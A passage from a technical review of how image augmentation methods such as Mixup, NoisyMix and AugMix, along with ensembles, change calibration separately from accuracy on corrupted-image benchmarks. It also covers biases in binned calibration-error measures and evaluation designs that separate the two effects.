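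Two versions of PixMix tested on CIFAR-100 provide the clearest evidence that its effect on calibration is partly separate from its effect on accuracy. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues mixed training images only with fractals and feature visualizations, not with altered copies of the training images. In the other, they generated new feature visualizations from the network as it trained. The two versions had almost the same error on corrupted images, 31.1% and 31.4%, but their RMS calibration errors were 6.0 and 12.7.

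## Can augmentation raise accuracy and make calibration worse?

Augmentation can make a network more accurate but worse calibrated on the same corrupted images. The clearest example is NoisyMix, which blends labels as well as images. In one experiment, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 75% to 91%, but the ECE rose from 17.6 to 20.8 points because the network became underconfident. There are fewer such examples among methods that keep each image's original label, such as AugMix and PixMix.

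### How blended labels lower confidence

Mixup averages two training images pixel by pixel with weights λ and 1 − λ, where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. It averages their labels with the same weights. If λ is 0.7 and the images show a frog and a truck, the network is trained to give the blend a probability of 70% for "frog" and 30% for "truck".

These targets penalise high confidence. With an ordinary label, raising the probability of the correct class always lowers the training loss. With the 70/30 label, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives "frog" a probability of 70%, and it rises to 1.39 at 99%.

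The mixing strength, α, controls how evenly Mixup blends each pair of images. At α = 0.2, the dominant image makes up about 90% of the blend on average, so most blends look almost like ordinary images. At α = 1, every mixing proportion λ is equally likely, and the dominant image averages 75%. A network trained on these blends also tends to be less confident on unblended test images.

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested whether Mixup's calibration benefit came from blending the labels or the images. They blended images as usual but gave each blend the full label of whichever image had the larger share. Blending only the images did not bring the calibration benefit of full Mixup. They also found that calibration on clean images was best with α between 0.2 and 0.4. Stronger mixing further reduced overconfidence but raised the ECE by making the networks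 underconfident.

*When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proves that Mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional statistical models, and that the benefit grows with the model's capacity. This result is compatible with strong mixing harming calibration by lowering confidence too far.

### NoisyMix on corrupted images

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) extends Mixup by blending either the images or the network's internal representations of them, and adding random noise. It also uses AugMix's altered copies and a similar consistency loss. In five training runs of an 18-layer network, average accuracy rose from 73.8% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.4% to 71.0% on CIFAR-100-C.

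Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on calibration in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They trained an 18-layer network of the same type for 200 passes through the training images, with α = 1 for both Mixup and NoisyMix, and computed the ECE with ten bins of equal width. They also trained versions with an added penalty, which the next part explains. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

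| Training method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.74% | 3.34 | 75.45% | 17.56 | 49.40% | 27.01 |
| Mixup | 95.60% | 14.03 | 79.25% | 12.44 | 53.29% | 11.64 |
| Mixup with penalty | 96.04% | 7.54 | 80.75% | 7.25 | 54.24% | 9.80 |
| NoisyMix | 95.64% | 20.23 | 91.47% | 20.76 | 71.60% | 21.88 |
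| NoisyMix with penalty | 95.73% | 8.49 | 91.72% | 7.77 | 71.46% | 12.95 |

Mixup improved both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images, although it made calibration much worse on clean ones. Compared with standard training, NoisyMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 16 points but also raised ECE by 3.2 points.

Hu and colleagues do not report mean confidence, but an ECE this large at this accuracy means the network was underconfident. In an overconfident bin, confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the bin's error rate. Together, the overconfident bins can therefore contribute at most the overall error rate, 8.5 points. At least 12.2 points must come from underconfident bins, which puts mean confidence at least 3.7 points below accuracy. If every bin was underconfident, mean confidence was about 71%.

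The accuracy-only prediction fails badly here. If the standard network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence on CIFAR-10-C was 93.0%. With that confidence and NoisyMix's accuracy, the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been 1.5 points. Calibration therefore may not improve even when the accuracy gain is very large and the original network is badly overconfident.

This outcome was unusual even for methods that blend labels. Hu and colleagues also tested Manifold Mixup, which blends only internal representations, and repeated the experiments on a Wide ResNet. The ECE was higher than with standard training in only one of 12 comparisons, which covered three methods, two architectures and two sets of corrupted images. On the Wide ResNet, NoisyMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 74.4% to 90.5% and lowered the ECE from 18.0 to 11.0, still far above the 1.8 expected from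 the accuracy gain alone.

NoisyMix's confidence may also have followed accuracy more closely than the ECE suggests. If the 18-layer network was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence fell by 4.7 points between clean and corrupted images, while its accuracy fell by 4.2. With standard training, confidence fell by about 5 points while accuracy fell by 19. On that assumption, NoisyMix's main fault was that its confidence was already about 20 points too low on clean images. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images would probably correct much of this error on corrupted images too, but the comparison did not include it.

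Erichson and colleagues had described NoisyMix as well calibrated based on results from much harder images. On ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions, NoisyMix raised a 50-layer network's accuracy from 36.2% to 45.7% and reduced its RMS calibration error from 19.7 to 3.9. The network was wrong on more than half of these images, so there was much more overconfidence to remove than on easier ones.

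### Changing calibration without changing accuracy

The added penalty provides something close to a controlled test, because it changes calibration while leaving accuracy almost the same. It comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a network for the worst case when the training data can shift slightly. That worst case is hard to compute, so Hu and colleagues approximate it by minimising

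$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i \;+\; \rho\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\nabla_x \ell_i\|^{q}\right)^{1/q}$$

The first term is the average training loss. In the second, the gradient ∇ₓℓᵢ measures how quickly the loss on image *i* changes as its pixels change, *q* is a fixed exponent, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore favours networks whose loss is not very sensitive to small changes in the image.

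With the penalty, NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C fell from 20.76 to 7.77, while accuracy rose by only 0.25 points. The accuracy gain can't explain the drop in ECE, because on its own it would have slightly raised the ECE of a network that was underconfident in every bin. If NoisyMix was underconfident in every bin both with and without the penalty, the penalty raised its mean confidence from about 71% to 84%.

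Results at other mixing strengths also suggest that the penalty works by raising confidence. On clean images, where networks trained with blended labels tend to be underconfident, the penalty lowered the ECE in all 24 comparisons. On corrupted images, it raised the ECE in four of 24, each time at the weakest mixing tested for that method. Those networks had the least underconfidence to correct, so raising their confidence could easily have made them overconfident. With Mixup at α = 0.2, for example, the penalty lowered the ECE from 3.5 to 1.4 on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 8.5 to 10.7 on CIFAR-100-C.

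Hu and colleagues used a single random seed for every run. They trained NoisyMix twice with the same mixing strength and the same ρ, on different hardware, and the ECE on CIFAR-10-C was 7.6 in one experiment and 10.7 in the other. Differences of 2 or 3 points could therefore be chance, including the 3.2 points by which NoisyMix without the penalty was worse than standard training. However, a second run without the penalty was also worse, with an ECE of 21.2. The 13-point improvement with the penalty is much larger than this variation, and it barely depended on ρ, with the ECE staying between 7.0 and 7.9 over a 50-fold range.

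### Is there a trade-off?

Hu and colleagues describe their results as a trade-off between accuracy on corrupted images and calibration, but the results for different mixing strengths only partly support this. The table shows results for NoisyMix on the 18-layer network, without the penalty.

| Mixing strength α | CIFAR-10-C, accuracy | CIFAR-10-C, ECE | CIFAR-100-C, accuracy | CIFAR-100-C, ECE |
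|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.49% | 4.17 | 69.04% | 4.07 |
| 0.4 | 91.25% | 9.29 | 70.22% | 11.94 |
| 0.6 | 90.81% | 9.22 | 70.22% | 10.53 |
| 1.0 | 91.45% | 21.17 | 71.26% | 21.67 |

On CIFAR-10-C, stronger mixing made calibration five times worse and did not improve accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points but also raised ECE by 17.6 points. Mixup without NoisyMix's other techniques had a milder trade-off on CIFAR-10-C. Raising α from 0.2 to 1 increased accuracy from 77.0% to 79.2% and ECE from 10.1 to 12.6.

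At α = 0.2, NoisyMix was much more accurate and much better calibrated than standard training. Testing only at that setting would have shown calibration improving with accuracy, as usual, while testing only at α = 1 would have shown the reverse on CIFAR-10-C. Hu and colleagues took α = 1 from the original papers on the methods, so the setting was not contrived. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) also reports that Mixup's calibration is highly sensitive to α.

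### Mixup and ensembles

Wen and colleagues had earlier found that Mixup and ensembles can interfere with each other. Both usually lower confidence, and together they can lower it too far. If a network is 4 points overconfident and each method lowers confidence by 4 points, either one alone would correct the overconfidence, but both together would leave the network 4 points underconfident.

Plots of confidence against accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images show that the Mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single Mixup network. Label smoothing, which also softens labels, similarly made ensembles' calibration worse, particularly when the smoothing was strong.

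The next table shows the effect of adding Mixup to ensembles of four Wide ResNets, some of which already used AugMix. Accuracy gains are in percentage points, and the arrows show the ECE before and after adding Mixup.

| Ensemble and dataset | Accuracy gain, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy gain, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 1.8 → 6.4 | 2.5 | 12.9 → 9.3 |
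| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 1.3 | 2.8 → 9.7 | 5.2 | 19.1 → 8.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.8 → 6.2 | 6.5 | 9.8 → 8.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 1.2 | 2.1 → 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.8 → 8.9 |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 1.0 → 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.6 → 2.8 |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 3.0 → 4.2 | 2.1 | 7.1 → 4.8 |
| Ordinary ensemble with AugMix, CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 0.6 → 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.3 → 4.3 |
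| Ordinary ensemble with AugMix, CIFAR-100 | 0.7 | 5.1 → 6.9 | 1.1 | 6.7 → 7.6 |

On clean images, Mixup improved accuracy and worsened calibration in every comparison. On corrupted images, it improved both in all four ensembles that didn't use AugMix. Those ensembles were probably overconfident under corruption, so lower confidence helped calibration.

The ensembles with AugMix had much less calibration error left to correct. Adding Mixup to them improved accuracy on corrupted images in all four cases but made calibration worse in three. ECE rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 points in those three, and the smallest increase could easily be chance. The results still suggest that the same method can improve calibration in an overconfident ensemble and worsen it in one that is already well calibrated.

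To avoid the harm on clean images, Wen and colleagues developed confidence-adjusted Mixup, or CAMixup. After each pass through the training data, it compares confidence with accuracy for each class on images held back from training. In the next pass, it applies Mixup only to classes where confidence is at least as high as accuracy. With a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, CAMixup applied Mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes, and to cars and ships, which are easier to recognise, in less than 10%.

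CAMixup worked well for BatchEnsembles. Compared with ordinary Mixup, it lowered the ECE on clean images from 6.4 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7 to 2.3 on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 points. On corrupted images, accuracy was slightly higher and the ECE almost unchanged. On clean ImageNet images, ordinary Mixup had done little harm to calibration. It raised a BatchEnsemble's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5% and its ECE from 2.0 to 2.1. CAMixup reduced the ECE to 1.5, with an accuracy of 77.4%.

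The correction was less complete for ordinary ensembles. On clean CIFAR-10, CAMixup reduced the ECE from 6.2 to 1.9, still higher than the 0.8 without Mixup. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the ECE from 8.0 to 4.4 while accuracy fell by 0.3 points, so calibration again improved without a gain in accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and the ECE by only 0.3.

### Methods that keep the original labels

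Calibration can also change independently of accuracy when the labels stay the same. Stickland and Murray trained BatchEnsembles without softening labels, using AugMix, small adversarial changes to the images, and stochastic depth, which randomly skips some of the network's connections during training. In some ensembles, each of the four members had a different strength of augmentation. They compared these with ensembles whose members all had the same strength or the same random mix of strengths.

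On corrupted images, varying the strength between members lowered the ECE in all six comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.0 points. Classification error differed by at most 0.3 points, with no consistent trend. The calibration gains are mostly modest, but accuracy can't account for them.

Stochastic depth also made calibration worse while slightly improving accuracy. Applied at the same strength to every member of a BatchEnsemble, it reduced error on CIFAR-100-C from 50.8% to 50.2% but raised the ECE from 19.9 to 28.7. On CIFAR-10-C, error fell from 27.0% to 26.0% and the ECE rose from 13.2 to 15.6. If the ensembles were overconfident in every bin, mean confidence on CIFAR-100-C rose by about 9 points while accuracy rose by less than one. In that case, calibration worsened because confidence rose too much, the opposite of what happened with NoisyMix.

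Accuracy also rose without better calibration in a few tests that didn't use softened labels. In the ImageNet-R tests by Erichson and colleagues, AutoAugment raised accuracy from 36.2% to 39.0%, but RMS calibration error barely changed, going from 19.7 to 19.9. When Wen and colleagues added AugMix to an ordinary ensemble on clean CIFAR-100 images, accuracy rose from 82.7% to 84.2%, but the ECE also rose, as described earlier.

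None of these closely matches NoisyMix. Stochastic depth alters the network rather than its training images, AutoAugment left calibration nearly unchanged, and the AugMix ensemble's calibration worsened only on clean images. On corrupted images, AugMix lowered the ECE in all six earlier comparisons. With so few methods tested, mostly on small CIFAR images, it is unclear how often augmentation that keeps the original labels improves accuracy under corruption but worsens calibration.

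## Can the way calibration is measured create or hide the link?

The usual way of measuring calibration error can make an accurate classifier look better calibrated than a less accurate one even when the two are equally well calibrated. The distortion is usually no more than a few points. It can determine which classifier looks better calibrated on clean images, where calibration errors are small, but it matters much less on badly corrupted ones.

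The trouble comes from the bins. Wide bins can average real miscalibration away, and bins with few predictions add apparent miscalibration by chance.

### How wide bins hide miscalibration

Suppose a bin covers confidences from 80% to 100%. Half of its predictions have 82% confidence, the other half have 98%, and 90% of each half are correct. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though every prediction's confidence is off by 8 points.

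Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. For any choice of bins, they also construct a case where the measured error is zero and the true RMS calibration error is at least 49 points. In practice the underestimate is smaller. They recalibrated an ImageNet network with 64.3% accuracy and measured an RMS error of about 2 points with 15 bins, but at least twice that with more bins.

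If all the predictions in a bin err in the same direction, their errors don't cancel and the ECE doesn't understate miscalibration. Wide bins therefore hide less miscalibration on badly corrupted images, where most networks are overconfident at all confidence levels, than on clean images after recalibration.

### How small bins create miscalibration

For a single prediction, let *C* be its confidence and *A* its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In a bin of *k* predictions, the measured difference between confidence and accuracy is the average of *C* − *A*. Let *d* be the true difference. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and averaging *k* independent values divides their variance by *k*, so

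$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})^2\bigr] = d^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C-A)}{k}$$

The last term is the bias. It is positive even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated and *d* is zero. Minderer and colleagues split the variance further:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C-A) = \alpha(1-\alpha)(1-2\delta) + \mathrm{Var}(C)$$

Here α is the bin's accuracy, and δ is the average confidence of its correct predictions minus that of its wrong ones. Confidence hardly varies within a narrow bin, so δ and Var(*C*) are close to zero and the bias is about α(1 − α)/*k*. This is largest at 50% accuracy, and above that, a more accurate classifier usually has a smaller bias.

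There are exceptions, because the bias depends on the accuracy in each bin, α, and not on overall accuracy. For example, two perfectly calibrated classifiers can both be 75% accurate but have different biases. If one always reports 75% confidence, its α(1 − α) is 0.1875. If the other reports 50% confidence for half its predictions and 100% for the rest, its average α(1 − α) is 0.125, and its bias is one third smaller.

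Below 50% accuracy, the bias instead tends to grow as accuracy rises. If a training method raises accuracy on severely corrupted images from 30% to 40%, its calibration gain will therefore tend to look slightly smaller than it is.

### The size of the bias

Minderer and colleagues measured ECE with 400 predictions per bin. If a perfectly calibrated classifier is right half the time in such a bin, the random error in the bin's accuracy is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. At 95% accuracy, the error is 1.1 points.

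A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an RMS calibration error about as large as this random error, and an ECE about 80% as large. This happens because taking absolute values makes all the random errors positive, so those above and below zero no longer cancel. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) call this "folding" in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries of prediction models*. The table gives the resulting floors in percentage points for a classifier whose predictions all have about the same confidence.

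| Accuracy | RMS floor, 400 per bin | ECE floor, 400 per bin | RMS floor, 100 per bin | ECE floor, 100 per bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

With 400 predictions per bin, a classifier with 95% accuracy would have a measured ECE 1.1 points lower than one with 50% accuracy, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

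Real classifiers spread their confidence over many levels, which lowers the floor somewhat. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) derives the exact bias for a perfectly calibrated model whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The expected squared error is almost exactly one sixth of the number of bins divided by the number of predictions. This gives an RMS floor of 4.1 points with 100 predictions per bin and 2.0 points with 400.

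The AugMix results use bins of 100 examples, so a larger test set would add bins instead of enlarging them and would not lower the floor. But the bias hardly affects the main comparison on CIFAR-10-C. Given average error rates of 29.0% with standard training and 12.5% with AugMix, the floors are at most about 4.5 and 3.3 points. Subtracting the squared floors from the squared RMS calibration errors and taking square roots lowers the error from 23.0% to 22.5% with standard training and from 8.5% to 7.8% with AugMix, so the calibration gain would be 14.7 points instead of 14.5.

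The floor matters more on clean images. With AugMix, the All Convolutional Network had an RMS calibration error of 2.2 and an error rate of 6.5% on clean images. At that error rate, the floor could be as high as 2.5 points, so the network may have been perfectly calibrated.

### A trend that changes direction with the number of bins

Minderer and colleagues showed that this bias can reverse a conclusion about accuracy and calibration. They compared BiT models of different sizes, with different amounts and lengths of pretraining, on clean ImageNet images after temperature scaling. ECE was nearly linear in classification error, but whether the slope was positive or negative depended on the number of bins. Using more bins leaves fewer predictions in each, which adds more bias to the ECE of less accurate models and pushes the slope towards more accurate models appearing better calibrated.

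In an invented example, model A is less accurate than model B but better calibrated, with a true RMS calibration error of 2.0 points against 2.5. The average variance of *C* − *A* within bins is 0.13 for model A and 0.08 for model B. Both models classify 40,000 images, and binning conceals none of their calibration error.

| Number of bins | Predictions per bin | Model A, measured RMS | Model B, measured RMS |
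|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2,667 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 400 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 100 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 6.0 | 5.1 |

With 15 or 100 bins, the less accurate model correctly appears better calibrated. With 400 or more, the more accurate one does.

The BiT comparison was especially vulnerable to bias, because temperature scaling had already reduced the true errors to a few points. Corruption makes these errors larger, and the bias in the ECE shrinks quickly as they grow. Suppose the random error in a bin's accuracy is 2.5 points. Taking the absolute value then adds 2.0 points to the average difference if the true difference is zero, 0.4 if it is 2.5 points, and less than 0.1 if it is 5. The bias in the RMS error shrinks more slowly. In bins of 100 with 50% accuracy, a true difference of 5 points produces an RMS error of about 7.1, and a true difference of 20 produces 20.6.

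Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found similar results in simulations for *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, generated artificial predictions with a known calibration error, and compared the known error with the measured one. Bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally fell as the true error rose. Even with 5,000 predictions, the standard method could give an error of 2 points for a perfectly calibrated model.

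Minderer and colleagues also repeated their ImageNet-C analysis with other versions of the ECE, including ones with different numbers and types of bins. The values changed, but the relationships between models did not. The sign reversal is therefore a weak reason to dismiss the correlation they found on corrupted images.

This bias is still a reason to distrust the smallest calibration errors in that analysis. A perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread confidence would have a measured ECE of about 1.6 points with 400 predictions per bin. AlexNet's fitted curve gives about 1.4 points at 50% classification error, so its true calibration error there could be close to zero. The bias is much too small to produce the large differences, such as the one between the BiT and ViT curves.

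### Correcting the bias

The simplest improvement is to give every bin the same number of predictions. Networks trained on CIFAR make most of their predictions with very high confidence, so if bins have equal width, the lower-confidence ones are nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-count bins for every binned method they tested. Model rankings are also more consistent with such bins. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with bins that adapt to the data and 0.37 with bins of equal width.

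A debiased estimator subtracts the expected random error from each bin. The version that Kumar and colleagues analysed comes from weather forecasting and replaces the squared difference in a bin with

$$(\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc})^2 - \frac{\mathrm{acc}\,(1-\mathrm{acc})}{k-1}$$

The correction subtracts the squared difference between confidence and accuracy expected from sampling noise alone. If a bin of 100 predictions has 55% confidence and 50% accuracy, the squared difference and the correction are both 0.0025, so the corrected value is zero. With this correction, the number of predictions needed for a reliable estimate provably grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins. However, the correction cannot recover miscalibration that averages out within a wide bin.

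Roelofs and colleagues proposed setting the number of bins automatically, by adding bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from one bin to the next. This method had the least bias for realistic networks, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated ones. When used to choose among three recalibration methods for ten classifiers, the standard ECE led to the best choice for three classifiers and the automatic version for seven.

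Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct absolute errors, which are harder to debias than squared ones. Their "plug-in" method treats the measured error as the true one and subtracts the upward bias that taking absolute values would then cause, which corrects too little when the true error is near zero. Their "inversion" method finds the true error that would produce the measured one on average. If the random error is 2.5 points and the measured error is 1.9, the plug-in method reduces it to 1.3 and inversion reduces it to zero.

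They tested these methods on medical prediction models, using smooth curves instead of bins. In simulations of perfectly calibrated models, the uncorrected error averaged 2.5 points, and inversion with one scaling factor for the whole curve reduced it to 0.8. For miscalibrated models, inversion removed most of the bias, but individual estimates were hardly any closer to the truth. When they tested the same well-calibrated model of deaths after heart attacks on larger samples, its uncorrected error fell from 1.3 points with 500 patients to 0.4 with 32,000.

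Resampling, or bootstrapping, draws many new test sets at random from the original predictions and recalculates the error for each. This shows how much the result varies by chance but does not remove the bias. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that folding affects the resampled errors too, so the resulting interval is too high and never includes zero. They suggest correcting each resampled error but have not yet tested how often the corrected intervals contain the true value.

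Two other methods avoid bins. Chatterjee and Barber sort predictions by confidence, subtract each prediction's confidence from its correctness (1 or 0), and average the products of neighbouring differences. In a calibrated model, neighbouring differences are independent random errors, so their product averages zero. If predictions with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the product averages 0.04, the square of the 0.2 gap.

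*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses part of the test data to learn where confidence is too high or too low and the rest to measure by how much. On average, this cannot overstate the true error. In the paper's tests on classifiers of tabular data, most methods that used the same predictions for both steps overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of V-ECE. But for two-class problems, the older methods were better at ranking models by their average absolute error, and comparisons of training methods often need such a ranking.

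No correction is reliable in every case. Chatterjee and Barber prove that, without assumptions about how accuracy varies with confidence, no method can guarantee a good estimate, however large the test set. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no bins, but it also reflects refinement.

### What averages over corruptions can hide

Studies usually average results over 15 corruptions and five severities. Averaging reduces random variation but not the upward bias, because the bias is upward in every test set. Averages can also make a calibration gain appear to follow an accuracy gain when the two occurred on different images. In this invented example, a training method affects noisy and blurred images differently.

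| Corruption | Accuracy gain (points) | Fall in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 10 | 0 |
| Blur | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

Mean confidence rose by 10 points on noisy images and fell by 10 on blurred ones. Yet if the network was overconfident in every bin, the averages exactly match what we would expect from a method that raises accuracy without changing mean confidence.

A few corruptions can also dominate the average. If ECE falls by 30 points on the three kinds of noise and rises by 2 on the other twelve corruptions, the average falls by 4.4 points, even though calibration gets worse on most corruptions.

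Combining all the predictions before computing the ECE can hide even more than averaging the ECEs of separate sets. Suppose a network reports 80% confidence on every image and is right on 90% of brightened images and 70% of noisy ones. Its ECE is 10 points on each set, so the average is also 10. If the two sets are equally large, the combined ECE is zero because the overall accuracy is 80%.

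## How can an evaluation separate the two effects?

An evaluation can separate the effects of accuracy and confidence by holding one fixed while the other changes. The most useful approach is to report mean confidence, fit a temperature for every model on clean images, and compare models that are equally accurate on the same corrupted images. Each control can mislead when used alone. Averages across corruptions and severities can hide opposite changes, so it is best to repeat the comparison for each corruption and severity.

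### Reporting mean confidence

Most of the augmentation studies reported accuracy and calibration error but not mean confidence, so readers can work it out only by assuming that every bin is overconfident. Evaluators already have the confidence of every prediction, so they can report the mean and the signed confidence gap without running the model again. The sign matters because higher accuracy alone usually improves calibration when a classifier is overconfident and worsens it when the classifier is underconfident.

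The evaluator can then compare the measured ECE with the ECE expected if mean confidence had stayed fixed. If mean confidence is reported separately for correct and wrong predictions, the evaluator can also compute the other version of the accuracy-only prediction, which holds confidence fixed within each group.

The measured ECE can match the predicted ECE even if the method changed the model's confidence, because increases on some images can cancel out decreases on others. Both models classify the same images, so the evaluator can check for this by averaging the absolute change in confidence across images.

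### Regressing calibration on classification error

With many models, an evaluator can ask whether each one is better calibrated than its accuracy would suggest. Minderer and colleagues did this for the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. The negative log-likelihood is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class. It is 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 2.30 for 10%, so lower is better. Across their models, they fitted the line

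$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i$$

where *x*ᵢ is model *i*'s classification error and *y*ᵢ is its score. The residual is the measured score minus the score on the line. If the line gives a Brier score of 0.28 at 20% error and a model with that error scores 0.26, its residual is −0.02, which is better than expected.

Minderer and colleagues removed the trend with classification error because both scores depend heavily on accuracy. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation above 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy on ordinary test images, and above 0.95 after temperature scaling. With the trend removed, the differences between model families were easier to see and largely agreed with those in ECE.

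The regression holds accuracy fixed only statistically, and it removes everything that varies with accuracy, including changes in confidence. In this invented example, three models are overconfident in every bin.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 92% | 32 |
| B | 70% | 87% | 17 |
| C | 80% | 82% | 2 |

All three models lie exactly on a line, so their residuals are zero, even though higher accuracy accounts for only part of the drop in ECE. From A to C, ECE falls by 30 points while accuracy rises by only 20. The other 10 points come from lower confidence. A residual of zero means only that a model's ECE is what a regression on these models predicts for its accuracy.

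The slope of ECE against classification error can show differences in confidence that the residuals don't. If models are overconfident in every bin and have the same mean confidence, ECE rises by one point for each point of classification error. Here it rises by 1.5 points, so the more accurate models are also less confident.

Residuals also depend on which models are used to fit the line. Sharifdeen and colleagues found that the correlation between accuracy and ECE could be positive or negative depending on the calibration method and the pretrained network, so a single line fitted to a mix of methods and networks could combine opposite trends. A better test of an augmentation method would fit the line to networks trained without it, then measure how far the augmented networks fall from that line, with all networks tested on the same corrupted images.

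Abe and colleagues similarly compared ensembles with the trend among single networks, but they predicted each performance measure on shifted images from its value on ordinary images. This did not work for ECE, because a network's ECE on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its ECE on shifted ones. The RMS calibration error gave a clearer trend on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the networks split into two groups by architecture, one much better calibrated under shift than the other. A single line fitted to both groups would run between them, and its residuals would mostly reflect which group a network belonged to.

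### Fitting a temperature for every model

Fitting a temperature to each model on clean images removes most differences in overall confidence between models. Ashukha and colleagues argue that fair comparisons of log-likelihood require this, because a poorly chosen temperature can change which method looks best. For their ensembles of 50-layer networks on ImageNet, test-time augmentation, which averages a model's predictions over several altered copies of each test image, worsened log-likelihood at the networks' original temperature but improved it when every method used its best temperature.

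Their tests used ordinary images. Minderer and colleagues applied the same control to corrupted images, and the apparent advantage of label smoothing disappeared. A test of augmentation can follow their procedure by fitting one temperature per model on clean images and applying it unchanged to every corrupted test set.

CIFAR has no separate validation set, and taking one from the training images would leave fewer to train on. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set into two random halves, fit the temperature on each half and measure performance on the other. They repeat this five times and average the results. On a corruption benchmark, an evaluator could fit the temperature on one half of the clean images and test on corrupted copies of the other half.

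Fitting a temperature on clean images controls for a model's initial calibration but not for its confidence on corrupted images. That temperature corrects too little when corruption is severe, so overconfident models keep much of their calibration error. Among models that are overconfident to the same confidence level, the more accurate one still has the smaller error. Scaling can also hide a benefit for people who work mostly with corrupted images and will not recalibrate the classifier, so it is worth reporting results both before and after scaling.

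Fitting a new temperature on each corrupted test set would not test how well the model handles corruption it hasn't been prepared for, because the fit uses labelled examples of that corruption. But the fitted temperature is still a useful measure of overconfidence, and Minderer and colleagues used it that way. A best temperature above 1 means that the model's original confidence was too high for those images, and one below 1 means that it was too low.

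### Comparing models at equal accuracy

If two models are equally accurate on the same images, overall accuracy can't explain a difference in their calibration. To test an augmentation method this way, an evaluator needs another network, such as a wider one, that reaches the same accuracy on corrupted images without the augmentation.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single wider network by measuring how much each improved the Brier score on every image, relative to one small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer CIFAR-10.1 photographs. So the ensemble and the wider network, which had similar overall accuracy, also tended to improve on the same images.

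The method used to match accuracy can also change confidence. A wider network may be more overconfident than the baseline, and stopping a network's training early to lower its accuracy may make it less overconfident. A matched comparison therefore shows whether augmentation gives better calibration than another way of reaching the same accuracy, but not what would have happened if only the baseline's accuracy had changed.

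Matching accuracy across severities is less reliable, because the models then classify different images. Matching the average over all corruptions has a similar problem, because one model could be better on noise and the other on blur.

A common test of how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones measures the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ashukha and colleagues warn that this number is not comparable across models, because even equally accurate models can make different mistakes on the same images, and each model is tested on detecting its own. They prefer to reject the same share of each model's least confident predictions and compare accuracy on the rest.

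When no close match exists, Minderer and colleagues identify the models that no other model beats on both accuracy and calibration. This set rarely changed when they used a different version of the ECE, even when the ranking by ECE alone changed. This comparison helps in choosing a model but doesn't separate the two effects.

### Selecting or reweighting predictions

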